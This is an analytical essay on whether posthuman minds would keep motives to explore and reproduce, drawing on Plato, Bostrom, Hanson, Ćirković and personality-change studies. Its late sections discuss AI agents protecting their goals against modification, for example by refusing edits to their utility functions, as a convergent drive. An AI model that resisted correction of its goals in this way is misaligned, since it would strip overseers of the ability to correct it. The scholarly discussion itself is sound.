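# Whether superintelligent or immortal posthuman minds would lose interest in exploration, discovery and reproduction

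## The question and the argument behind it

Many depictions of the far future show posthumans, possible descendants of humans with capacities far beyond any present human's, spreading from star to star, making discoveries and multiplying on a vast scale. Critics doubt that posthumans would want to do these things. They argue that people explore because there is so much they do not know, and have children because they die and because evolution shaped them to, so a mind that knew everything and never died would have no reason to do either. The dispute is primarily philosophical, since it concerns where motives come from, but it also involves how long-lived and well-informed people actually behave and why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations expanding.

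### Diotima on gods and mortals

Both halves of the critics' reasoning have precedents in Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates recounts what he learned from Diotima of Mantinea, a wise woman who may not have existed. She told him that gods do not seek wisdom because they are already wise, and that mortals have children because it is the closest they can come to living forever.

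The remark about wisdom rests on a principle that Socrates has just persuaded Agathon, his host, to accept, that one can desire only what one lacks. Plato has Socrates argue that a strong man cannot wish to be strong, because he has his strength whether he wishes it or not. A healthy man may say that he wants health, but he means that he wants to stay healthy in the future. Gods are wise and nothing threatens their wisdom, so they have nothing to desire where wisdom is concerned.

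Ignorance alone does not produce the desire for wisdom either, because ignorant people who are satisfied with themselves don't notice what they lack and so don't seek it. The lovers of wisdom are those in the middle, who lack it and know that they lack it. By this standard, a mind far wiser than any human would still be a philosopher rather than a god if it were aware of gaps in its knowledge, so much will depend on which kind of omniscience a posthuman could reach. Diotima's version of the argument is probably not the oldest, since Socrates already denies in Plato's *Lysis* that the wise, "whether they be gods or men", still love wisdom. Most scholars place that dialogue earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Friendship and Eros*.

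In Plato's text, Diotima explains reproduction by arguing that people love the good and want to possess it forever, so they must also want to live forever. Mortals cannot, and the closest they can come is to leave a new creature in place of the old one. She adds that the same replacement happens within a single life, as a person's hair, flesh and bones change and study replaces knowledge that has been forgotten. Only the divine, she says, lasts by staying exactly the same. The offspring need not be children, and she considers Homer's poems and Solon's laws better offspring that bring their makers more honour.

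Diotima also uses mortality to explain why animals starve and fight for their young, even though they can hardly have reasoned about death.

Diotima explains why mortals reproduce, but she does not say that immortals have no children. In her own myth, the god Resource is the son of Cunning and the father of Love, who is conceived after the feast for Aphrodite's birth. She does say that gods do not desire wisdom, because they already have it, but this reasoning covers only desire that comes from need. *The Virtues of Platonic Love*, a scholarly reading of the speech, agrees that a perfect god would not feel this kind of desire, *erôs*. It contrasts *erôs* with *philia*, a care for others that can come from generosity, which a being that lacked nothing might still act on.

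### Hand's superintelligent loner

*The Superintelligent Loner* (2015), an essay by Kevin Hand, a planetary scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a short modern version of the argument. It begins with a puzzle that goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi. A civilisation that builds computers should soon build intelligent machines, and machines that travel and copy themselves could populate the galaxy within a few hundred million years, a short time compared with the universe's age of 13.8 billion years. Yet nobody sees them. Some people infer that technological life has not arisen elsewhere, but Hand suggests that the machines may exist and have no wish to go anywhere.

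Hand writes that humans explore for resources, for freedom and out of curiosity. Becoming superintelligent would "in large part" take care of freedom and curiosity. He treats reproduction as part of the need for resources, and calls it a "non-issue" for an immortal machine that can repair itself. He doubts that even the need for resources would keep such a mind exploring for long, because at some point the matter and energy of one star system should be enough for any calculation or simulation it wanted to run. He does allow for one move, since a star like the Sun will fail in several billion years and the machine would have to find a stable M-dwarf, a small, cool star, and settle there.

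Hand's loner is still curious. It might want to check its simulations against the world, but it would stay at home and send robots, into a black hole if necessary. It goes on running simulations year after year for "the pure satisfaction of getting it right". Hand sees a human precedent in the people who pushed back the intellectual frontier, who have rarely been the ones who pushed back the physical one, with Darwin as perhaps the only true exception. His machine has given up colonies and offspring but kept something very like the pleasure of finding out. The broader claim that such a mind would lose interest in discovery itself goes beyond what he wrote.

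### What the words mean

"Posthuman" has had many uses. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. A person of ordinary intelligence who stays fit for a thousand years therefore qualifies, as does someone with superhuman intelligence who dies at eighty. The argument about curiosity concerns superhuman intelligence, and the argument about reproduction concerns long life. A posthuman could easily have one without the other, and could be biological or digital.

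A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms humans in almost every kind of thinking, and it may never have been human. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the original's motives, perhaps even after enhancement, whereas a mind engineered from scratch need not care at all about food, reproduction or protecting offspring. One can ask whether a copied mind would keep its human motives, but the same question applies to an engineered mind only if it had such motives in the first place.

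"Immortal" is the most ambiguous term in the question. It can describe a being that does not age but can still die by accident, violence or choice, or one that cannot die at all. The philosopher John Martin Fischer credits the labels for these, "medical" and "true" immortality, to Stephen Cave. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of immortal life. The first must continue whatever the person wishes, the second is free of bodily decay but can be ended by injury, and the third ends only if the person chooses. In his experience, most advocates of life extension want one of the latter two.

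Writers switch between these meanings of "immortality" even when they know the difference. *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality*, an article in the journal *Nordicum-Mediterraneum*, identifies several who do this. It notes that the bioethicist John Harris uses the word for everything from modest life extension to truly infinite survival, while remarking that "even 'immortals' could be killed". The article also cites Peter Singer's warning that what is true of an infinite life may not be true of a life of three hundred years. Strict immortality seems out of reach for embodied beings because, according to an essay from USC Dornsife, precautions can reduce the risk of a fatal accident but never remove it.

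The slide matters here because Hand's machine, unlike Diotima's gods, can die. It repairs itself, but it would perish if it did not leave a dying star, so on these definitions it is only unageing. By Diotima's reasoning it would still count as a mortal and have a mortal's reason to leave something behind.

A final motive is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental motive is a desire for something because it helps one get something else. Diotima relies on this difference when she says, in Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, that there is no need to ask why a man desires happiness, since "the answer is already final". A desire can be both final and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. An astronomer may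 likewise survey nearby stars out of curiosity, which is a final motive to find things out, and because the survey could reveal a place to live. With that second motive, the astronomer might continue the survey even after losing the curiosity.

A motive's evolved function is the effect on survival or reproduction that explains why the motive evolved. People can have the motive without wanting that effect or knowing about it. Contraception is the standard example. Robert Wright, whom Econlib (2010) quotes, explains that natural selection worked mainly by giving people a love of sex and then a love of the babies that resulted, rather than an overwhelming conscious desire for children. That was enough for most of history, but contraception let people have sex without having babies, and many did. An article in the magazine Discover adds adoption and vows of celibacy as examples of behavior that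 spreads none of a person's genes.

*Read the Sequences*, a site that hosts essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same point about anger and taste, describing organisms as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, but someone who has just been punched in the nose is not trying to have a child. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now live in one with cheap chocolate.

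### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand, the critics' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Present motives to explore and reproduce come from ignorance, death and natural selection.
2. Posthumans will be free of these conditions.
3. Motives fade when the conditions that produced them are gone.

Therefore posthumans will lose these motives.

The conclusion follows only if the opening premise means that the motives to explore, discover and reproduce come entirely from ignorance, death and natural selection. If curiosity has another source, a mind could lose all its ignorance and remain curious.

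"Come from" also covers several different relations. Ignorance is a state the curious person is in now, and if Plato's Socrates is right that desire needs a lack, then wanting to know something ends when we learn it, much as hunger ends with a meal. Death is often a reason for wanting something. Someone who wants an heir because life is short has an instrumental motive, which lapses if life stops being short. Natural selection is a past cause that built the mind and its wants. To apply here, the third premise has to mean that a mind will drop its wants once the process that built them no longer operates, and the fact that hunger ends with a meal is not evidence for that.

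The third premise resembles a recent philosophical argument by Samuel Scheffler. According to Danaher's account for IEET, Scheffler argues that much of what humans value depends on life ending, and would lose much of its sense without death. People measure achievement by stages of life, so learning to read is a triumph at five but not at forty. Ideas such as loss, illness, security and harm get much of their content from the danger of death. And choosing one thing means giving up another mainly because time is short.

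Scheffler's argument concerns strict immortality. Danaher thinks that some of the reasoning would also apply to lives that can still end, but he supposes that certain values, such as pleasure and the growth of theoretical knowledge, do not depend on any threat to life. If so, an end to death might unsettle a great deal in human life without changing the wish to understand.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

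People who make this argument may be trying to prove the strong conclusion in the list above, that the motives will vanish, or only the modest conclusion that nobody is entitled to assume they will last. The strong conclusion requires far more proof.

The strong conclusion is a prediction about minds that do not yet exist, so the evidence for it has to come from similar cases. One would want to know whether people grow less curious as they learn more, and whether people who expect longer lives have fewer children for that reason. One would also have to rule out anything that might preserve or restore these motives, such as a posthuman's decision to keep them or a process that favours minds that still have them. By Hand's figures, a single lineage that kept copying itself could fill the galaxy in a few hundred million years, so a forecast that posthumans will stay quietly at home has to hold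 for very nearly all of them. A weaker forecast, that most posthumans would lose interest, would need less evidence, but one could infer little from it about what the galaxy would end up looking like.

A mind that loses one motive for an activity may still have others. A posthuman with no curiosity could explore to find energy or stay safe, as Hand's loner does when its star dies.

The modest conclusion requires much less than the strong one. A credible account of how posthuman motives could differ from human ones is enough to block the inference from "humans want this" to "posthumans will want it". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would supply one. It holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. If that is right, a superintelligence could have no curiosity, or more than any human has ever had. The thesis therefore supports the modest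 conclusion but counts against any version of the strong one that derives the loss of a motive from intelligence alone. Contraception also supports the modest conclusion, on a smaller scale, because it shows that a change of circumstances can separate sex from having children, though the two had gone together for as long as there had been people. The modest conclusion is also all that the astronomer Milan Ćirković needs for his complaint that futurists credit posthumans with the motives of present-day humans.

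## Do predictions about posthumans assume present human motives?

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that transhumanists, who want technology to overcome basic human limitations, hold contradictory beliefs about motives. Most of them expect posthumans to leave biology behind and become uploads (minds copied from brains onto computers), robots or perhaps a single hive mind. They also tend to explain human origins, and even human culture, by natural selection. He reasons that if biological motives shaped human history, those motives should become largely irrelevant once the biology is gone. Yet transhumanists usually predict that posthumans will pursue the same Darwinian aims with better equipment, "just new means toward old ends".

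### The case against old ends

Ćirković applies this reasoning to expansion and reproduction. Species fill every niche they can because this improves their chances of survival and reduces competition. He attributes this habit to natural selection, and thinks life and intelligence could exist without it. He explains the desire for many children the same way. Digital minds would have no genes to pass on, and could copy themselves so easily that words like "parenthood" and "kin" might change their meaning. He concludes that these evolved drives would become "marginal, if not entirely extinct", and that most of the motivation for an interstellar empire would disappear with them.

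His example, the uploaded citizens of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, is an odd choice for his purpose. He describes them as copying themselves, sending the copies on intergalactic trips and "expanding freely", all without any biological imperative. The example illustrates how an activity could continue after losing its biological motive, though a novel is not evidence of what uploads would do.

Ćirković doesn't think posthumans would lose their curiosity. He expects them to live in compact civilisations close to home and to watch the rest of the galaxy carefully with probes and instruments, partly for research. He suggests that the biological drives could be replaced by the goal of maintaining and improving knowledge and intelligence, which the historian of science Steven Dick considers the central driving force of cultural evolution. If Ćirković is right, posthumans would have less reason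 to colonise and reproduce but just as much reason to make discoveries.

The novelist Hugh Howey reaches a similar conclusion by considering moral progress in his blog post *That's Not Us in the Future*. He complains that people expect technology to race ahead but assume that "we'll be the same people when we get there". Baby Boomers did not think like Victorians, he writes, and whole generations once convinced themselves that slavery was reasonable. He expects people in the future to be as disgusted by present customs, such as eating animals, as people now are by the old sport of torturing cats.

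Howey believes a civilisation has only a few centuries when it can settle the galaxy and is still backward enough to want to. After that, it will realise that a population growing without limit would fill the galaxy and then the universe, so expansion would only delay the problem and do harm along the way. He compares the urge to fill every niche to an urge to eat all the doughnuts. To show that people can outgrow such urges, he points to falling birth rates and says that couples in some countries have turned down government money offered for having more children. A reader of his post replied that colonisation often starts with small groups who want to get away from the majority's society. If so, moral progress among the majority would not prevent colonisation.

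### What Hanson and Bostrom assume

Ćirković quotes his opponent Hanson (1998), who asks in *The Great Filter* why the universe looks dead and argues that human descendants have a decent chance of colonising the solar system and then other stars and galaxies. Ćirković responds, "But why should they".

In the same paper, the economist Hanson had given an answer that does not depend on what most posthumans want. He expects expansion "even when most our descendants are content to navel-gaze", because a few individuals are enough to fill an empty niche. He also considers the idea that intelligent beings who control their own genes could free themselves from biological imperatives. He replies that crabgrass does not spread to fulfil an imperative. Organisms have always been free to have any purpose, he argues, and the ones whose purposes led to the most reproduction came to dominate.

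Hanson acknowledges that this argument requires posthumans to differ from one another and to be free to act on their differences. He thinks that only something like a strong world government with control over reproduction could prevent this. Ćirković cites the biologist Julian Huxley's view that natural selection will have no role in the transhumanist stage of evolution. They therefore disagree more about whether selection will continue than about what a typical posthuman will feel.

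Hanson writes that even people addicted to virtual reality would probably want more and more mass and energy to run better computers, and should want to spread out in case of local disasters. The point about disasters assumes little about their motives, since a mind with almost any aim does better if it survives. But the point about computers assumes that these people would never decide their simulations were good enough. Kevin Hand supposed instead that the matter and energy of one star system would eventually be enough for his superintelligent loner. Neither offers evidence about whether such an appetite has a limit, or what that limit would be.

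In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) says that a civilisation able to spread through the galaxy might prefer to stay at home and live in harmony with nature, but he gives five reasons to doubt that this explains why we see no sign of other civilisations. Two of them are open to Ćirković's objection. Bostrom observes that life on Earth has spread everywhere it can, even into radioactive waste dumps, and that humans have settled the whole planet and keep a space station in orbit at vast expense. Natural selection produced all of these creatures, so their behaviour is weak evidence about minds that it did not produce.

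Bostrom's other reasons do not require posthumans to resemble humans. Most resources are in space, and a civilisation could use them to support a growing population or to build temples, supercomputers "or whatever structures a civilization values". This assumes that the civilisation values something that requires a great deal of matter, but does not assume what that is. Bostrom adds that a civilisation with no wish to expand might change its mind after fifty thousand years, which is a short time for a galaxy. This argument relies on motives changing, whereas Ćirković faults futurists for assuming that they stay the same. Finally, a single expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy, whatever the others wanted.

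The charge fits a second essay by Bostrom even less well. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) lists the colonisation of the galaxy among the open questions about the future. Ćirković cites the essay for the idea that a posthuman society would have about a trillion members, a number Ćirković considers a benchmark for mammals that evolved on Earth. But Bostrom counts a society as posthuman if it has at least one of several characteristics, so a small society could qualify if its members lived long enough. Bostrom also expects drugs and other neurotechnologies to let people adjust their personalities, emotions and moral character, so he can hardly be assuming that human motives will stay the same.

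Bostrom also avoids assuming that people will always want to continue research. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He notes that someone could accept the conjecture and still believe that research will stop.

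He goes on to argue that humans are unlikely to give up technological development before they reach a posthuman condition. Enough people would have to turn against it to halt a process that now looks inexorable, and their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years and longer. This argument depends on the difficulty of enforcing a ban on people who still want to continue. It doesn't apply to posthumans who simply stopped caring about research, because no ban would be needed to stop them.

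The contradiction Ćirković describes may be common among transhumanists, but he doesn't document how common. Hanson and Bostrom mostly avoid it by arguing from selection, the usefulness of resources or the variety of possible civilisations. The criticism applies better to writers who conclude that posthumans will spread simply because life always has.

### How well people foresee changes in themselves

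Howey blames "hubris and ego" for the habit of imagining the future with ourselves in it. Psychologists have looked for a similar tendency in how people predict their own futures. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people, most of them reached through the website of a popular television show. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. They then completed it again, randomly assigned to answer either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the change predicted by people of a given age with the change recalled by people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered.

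Two further studies bear more directly on motives. When 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism, they again expected less change than people ten years older reported. Another 7,130 adults answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of vacation, with the same result. In both studies the gap was smaller among older people but persisted among those over fifty.

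A small experiment with 170 adults tested whether the error affects decisions. Some named their favourite band and said how much they would pay now to see it perform in ten years, averaging $129. Others named the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week, averaging $80. Economists call a closely related mistake projection bias. People judge what they will want later by what they want now, as hungry shoppers do when they buy too much food. The concert prices seem to show this bias over a period of years.

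In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a critique for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2013) doubted that the comparison was fair. People asked about a former favourite might have seen the band many times since, or disliked its later albums, and nobody can know this yet about a current favourite. He also objected that the researchers had relied on memory instead of following people for ten years. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and compared their results with a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a measure of stability, where higher scores mean less change, actual personalities scored 0.52, remembered ones 0.51 and predicted ones 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change, although the two surveys used different questionnaires.

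A more serious problem, which Jarrett also raised, is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less. Her best single forecast is no change, even though she is certain to change by two points. If *c* is the change, the predictors give something like |E(*c*)|, the size of the average change, while the reporters give E(|*c*|), the average size of the change. The first can never be larger than the second, so predicted change could be smaller than reported change even if everyone understood their prospects perfectly.

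The study of preferences has a similar weakness. If each of someone's five favourites has a 40 percent chance of changing, the best answer to each question is "the same", so the person will predict no changes even though two will change on average. The researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which avoids the problem of direction, and found the same gap. That result again depends on memory, and on a rather vague question.

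In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of an American survey, roughly nine years apart. The same 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their future ratings. About 38 percent predicted the amount of change correctly, 26 percent expected too much change and 36 percent too little. Younger adults tended to expect too much improvement and older ones too much decline.

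Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people underestimated the size of their own changes by 0.15 points on average. They argued that individuals' satisfaction rose and fell even though the average hardly moved. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found nearly the same gap when they ignored direction. People predicted 0.82 points of change on average and experienced 0.97. But Busseri and Harris replied that direction matters, and that people who expected too little change were still a minority. The reanalysis also does not solve the problem of unknown direction, because it compares one forecast per person with the size of the change that followed.

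The best recent evidence comes from *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't rely on people's memories or guesses about their own futures. The researchers asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change in the population, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. They then estimated the real changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents thought that the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience) changed less than nearly everything else on the list. In the surveys, these traits changed about as much as income, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. The respondents seemed to misjudge change only in personality.

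It is unclear how far any of this applies to forecasts about distant descendants. *Forever young* (2024), a study in the journal *Cognition*, found the illusion in children aged 4 to 11, but not when the researchers asked children about other people. Forecasts about posthumans are also about other people, if posthumans are people at all. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared Americans with Japanese people and found a stronger illusion in the Americans, according to Young's summary for the British Psychological Society.

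The studies give some reason to doubt the feeling that one's present character is permanent, especially if one hopes to live for a thousand years. They don't show which motives would change or in which direction. One could even extrapolate from them that character becomes more stable with age, since older participants in the 2013 studies both remembered and predicted less change than younger ones.

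### Motives that outlive their causes

The critics have to show more than that motives will change, because they predict that particular motives will fade. They rely on their third premise, that motives fade when the conditions that produced them are gone. This is plausible for a motive such as wanting an heir because life is short. It is much less plausible for wants that natural selection built into a mind, because minds do not check whether their wants still help their genes. People still crave chocolate, for example, long after the scarcity that shaped their taste buds.

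Ćirković's case depends on blurring the difference between a motive and an evolved function. He says in passing that by "motivation" he may mean an adaptive strategy and not anything conscious, and in that sense a species can have a motive to reduce competition by filling its niche. But the people who settled distant islands presumably wanted land, safety or adventure, and few of them can have been thinking about competition between species. He also confuses explanation with justification when he writes that a postbiological society would have no "biological explanation/justification" for expansion. Evolution explains how a want arose, but those who have the want never needed that explanation to justify it.

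How posthumans come about also matters, although Ćirković says it doesn't for his purposes and treats uploads and robots as interchangeable scenarios. Bostrom describes uploading as scanning a brain and reproducing the mind on a computer "with memory and personality intact". If it worked as described, a person who wanted children and long voyages would still want them after being uploaded, despite having no genes left to pass on. Hunger might be an exception if the copy left out the body that produces it. A robot that engineers designed from scratch might never have such wants.

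A better argument for gradual loss is that traits can decay over many generations once selection no longer maintains them, as eyes have in cave fish. Ćirković mentions genetic drift as one process that might take over from natural selection. But drift works through imperfect copying, and Bostrom expects each copy of an upload to be exact, so drift would change uploads very little. Uploads would still change through experience, as people do, and they might choose to edit themselves. If they lost a motive in either of these ways, the cause would be experience or choice rather than the end of natural selection.

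Howey's example of falling birth rates is also weaker support for the premise than it first appears. People began to have fewer children while they were still mortal, biological and shaped by natural selection, which are the conditions that supposedly produce the desire for children. Like the example of contraception, this supports the modest conclusion, but it does not show that immortality or a digital body would reduce that desire.

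### The critics' own human traits

Critics who make alternative predictions about posthumans must also assume motives for them, and they often choose recognisably human ones. Ćirković argues that digital worlds will attract "communities and individuals tending to perfectionism", because minds can reshape a digital world without limit, unlike the physical world. He gives no reason to expect posthumans to be perfectionists. On politics, he notes that the ancient Greeks associated empire with tyranny, and hopes that future generations will share their aversion. He concedes in general terms that nobody can be sure of having escaped anthropocentric bias, since there is no clear standard for it.

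Howey's forecast is more open to the charge of assuming present motives, because he insists that people in the future will not think as we do, yet predicts what they will think. He expects his grandchildren's generation to be "much wiser and better behaved", and suggests that people who, like him, live in small homes and give away their belongings may be an early sign of this change. A Victorian confident of moral progress might similarly have predicted descendants with even stricter Victorian manners. By Howey's own reasoning, later generations could find his restraint as strange as he finds the customs of the past.

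Hanson had already made a similar complaint about earlier writers. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that civilisations would either destroy themselves or lose their territoriality and aggression, and Michael Papagiannis thought that only those that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive. Hanson called such theories "more like wishful thinking". He wrote that these writers had not explained why nearly every civilisation would take the same path, which would be necessary to account for an empty sky.

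Predictions based on boredom, contentment or the idea of children as replacements all assume particular human motives. A mind with nothing new to learn would be bored only if it still wanted novelty, so predicting its boredom assumes that this human desire will outlast the means of satisfying it. Contentment depends on having wants that can be satisfied. A person who has eaten enough stops eating, but a mind that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would have no similar stopping point. In Diotima's account, mortals have children to replace themselves, a reason that an unageing parent might lose. A posthuman who wanted new minds to exist for their own sake would still have a reason to create them, however long it lived.

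Both sides can therefore project human motives onto posthumans, but this does not make all their claims equally weak. Saying only that human motives may not last avoids the problem, because it predicts no particular motive. Arguments from resources or safety are also fairly secure, because energy and survival are useful for a wide range of aims. Forecasts that depend on what posthumans will find satisfying are most at risk, such as Hand's picture of a superintelligence that stays at home for the pleasure of getting its simulations right.

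### Finney on insects and posthumans

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) considers whether anyone today can say anything useful about what posthumans will want if they are as far above humans as humans are above insects. In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians, an early transhumanist mailing list, he points out that insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand humans proves little. He thinks it is fairer to ask whether insects can predict humans at the level of detail that matters to insects.

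Simple animals can, to a fair extent, predict human behaviour without understanding human thought. A butterfly has a built-in model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, so it avoids humans, some of whom are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived alongside people without any idea of what people are thinking. Finney concludes that humans may likewise be able to predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought. He suggests that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be an example.

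The analogy has a gap that Finney does not discuss. Insects got their successful rules from a very long history of encounters with larger animals, in which those with bad rules died. Humans have never met a posthuman, so they would have to work out their rules by reasoning, without past failures to correct them.

Still, his butterfly example suggests that the predictions worth attempting are those that don't depend on knowing posthumans' motives. The butterfly's rule of flying away works whether the approaching human wants to pin it in a collection, photograph it or just walk past, because flying away takes little effort. Hanson's claim that the kinds of mind that reproduce most will come to predominate also holds for any set of motives, provided that minds vary, pass on their purposes and are free to act on them. Predicting that posthumans will be curious or bored, however, requires guessing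 the motive itself.

If Finney is too optimistic and humans cannot predict posthuman motives at all, then nobody has grounds to say whether posthumans will keep exploring and reproducing. It would be a mistake to assume they will be inactive just because no human can think of anything they would want to do, as it would be for a flea to assume the same of a dog's owner.

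## Would minds that can edit their motives keep them?

Uploads and other posthumans might be able to edit their own motives. Whether they still wanted to explore or have children in a million years would then depend partly on which changes they chose.

Motives already change without anyone deciding to change them. Someone who loved travel might spend two centuries on other things and find that the wish to travel has gone. Motives also change through reflection, as when a woman asks herself why she wants children, decides that she was mostly afraid of being forgotten, and stops wanting them. A mind with access to its own workings could also edit its motives directly, by deleting one, strengthening it or adding a new one.

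According to the standard argument, a mind that could edit its final motives would usually leave them alone. If this is right, a mind that wanted to keep a motive could also counter drift by checking itself for gradual changes and reversing them. The argument applies less clearly to changes made through reflection, since people who change their minds in this way usually think they have corrected a mistake.

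### Why a mind would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent wants it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he imagines a book-loving agent that takes an arsonist's suggestion and adopts the goal of burning books. It would then work against everything it had wanted before, so an agent that foresaw this would refuse. Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves carefully before making any edit, because a mistake about goals would affect everything they did afterwards.

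Bostrom makes the same argument in general terms. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them. He thinks for software minds, which could switch bodies and make exact copies of themselves, keeping their goals might matter more than preserving any particular body or copy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the goals that writers commonly expect nearly any rational agent to have.

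Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will often replace its instrumental goals as it learns more. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a mind to keep wanting an heir if it wanted one only because life was short.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at every step both what to do in the world and which utility function it will have next. They call an agent realistic if it maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏu₀(hₖ), where u₀ is its present utility function, hₖ is everything that has happened by step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏuₖ(hₖ), where uₖ is the utility function it will have at step k.

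The hedonistic agent can easily get the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), by giving itself a utility function that always returns the maximum of 1. The realistic agent gains nothing by doing this, because it still scores the future with its original utility function, u₀, and a future self that no longer cares what happens will probably score badly on u₀.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a "realistic" agent, which judges by its present goals and foresees how each edit to itself will change its actions, makes only harmless edits. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already given a similar proof for agents that edit themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. The later proof drops that condition but requires foresight. An agent that judges by its present goals but does not realise that an edit will change how it acts is indifferent to editing and could ruin itself by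 accident. The realistic agent knows exactly what each edit would do to it, which no human does and a posthuman might not either.

### The titanium cubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to happiness and curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and ask whether it would redesign itself to pursue happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy after the change and would never want to go back. But it also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it declines.

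They then put a human in the same position. An alien offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg to be left that way, but this is no reason to take it now, because you don't yet care about cubes when you make the decision.

An AI that investigated things only because the results were useful would likewise refuse a pill that would make it curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this pill to a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug would not help anyone buy groceries, and someone addicted to it might stand there opening and closing the door.

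The same reasoning gives a mind that already loves discovery a reason to keep that love, since it could foresee that without it, many questions it now wants to answer would go unanswered. This counts against the critics' premise that motives fade when the conditions that produced them are gone, because a posthuman might outlive those conditions and still refuse to delete its curiosity. But the argument gives no reason to become curious to a posthuman that has already lost its curiosity or to an engineered mind that never had any.

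It also protects exploration only if the mind values exploration for its own sake. Designers sometimes make an agent explore by having it try random actions, which usually lowers its expected score. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent might remove this behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with a basic drive to be curious might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation of what is worth learning.

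### Goals that can lapse without loss

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-rationality, which is about taking suitable steps towards whatever ends one has, does not require an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Because she refused cake only after abandoning the goal, they conclude that she never failed to take the means to an end she had at the time.

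In a LessWrong discussion, a critic offered a variation on another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. In replies to other commenters, Southan argued that an abandoned goal is no longer the agent's goal, so means-rationality does not require the agent to pursue it. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the paper does not predict what agents will do.

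The critic seems right about Marian, who wants the wall to be blue and can see that it will not be. Ronya's case is less clear, because she may want cake only as long as she likes it. Many desires are like this. A hungry person wants dinner, but does not usually want to make sure they will be hungry again tomorrow.

A curious mind could want discovery to continue, or it could just want answers to particular questions. An astronomer who wants to know what dark matter is has a reason to stay interested until she finds out, but she might not mind losing interest in the remaining questions ten thousand years later. Similarly, a couple can want a child now without wanting to want children forever. The goal-preservation argument therefore applies fully to a posthuman who wants discovery to continue, but hardly at all to one who is merely curious about a succession of things.

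### Reasons to change a goal

Bostrom allows several exceptions even for the more lasting kind of goal. If others can inspect a mind's goals, it may gain by having goals they trust, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners verify this. It might also change its goals to please or annoy others who care what they are. It might have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate. And if part of its utility function takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, it might delete that part. Omohundro adds a case that he credits to Carl Shulman, in which a mind gives itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it, and shows this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

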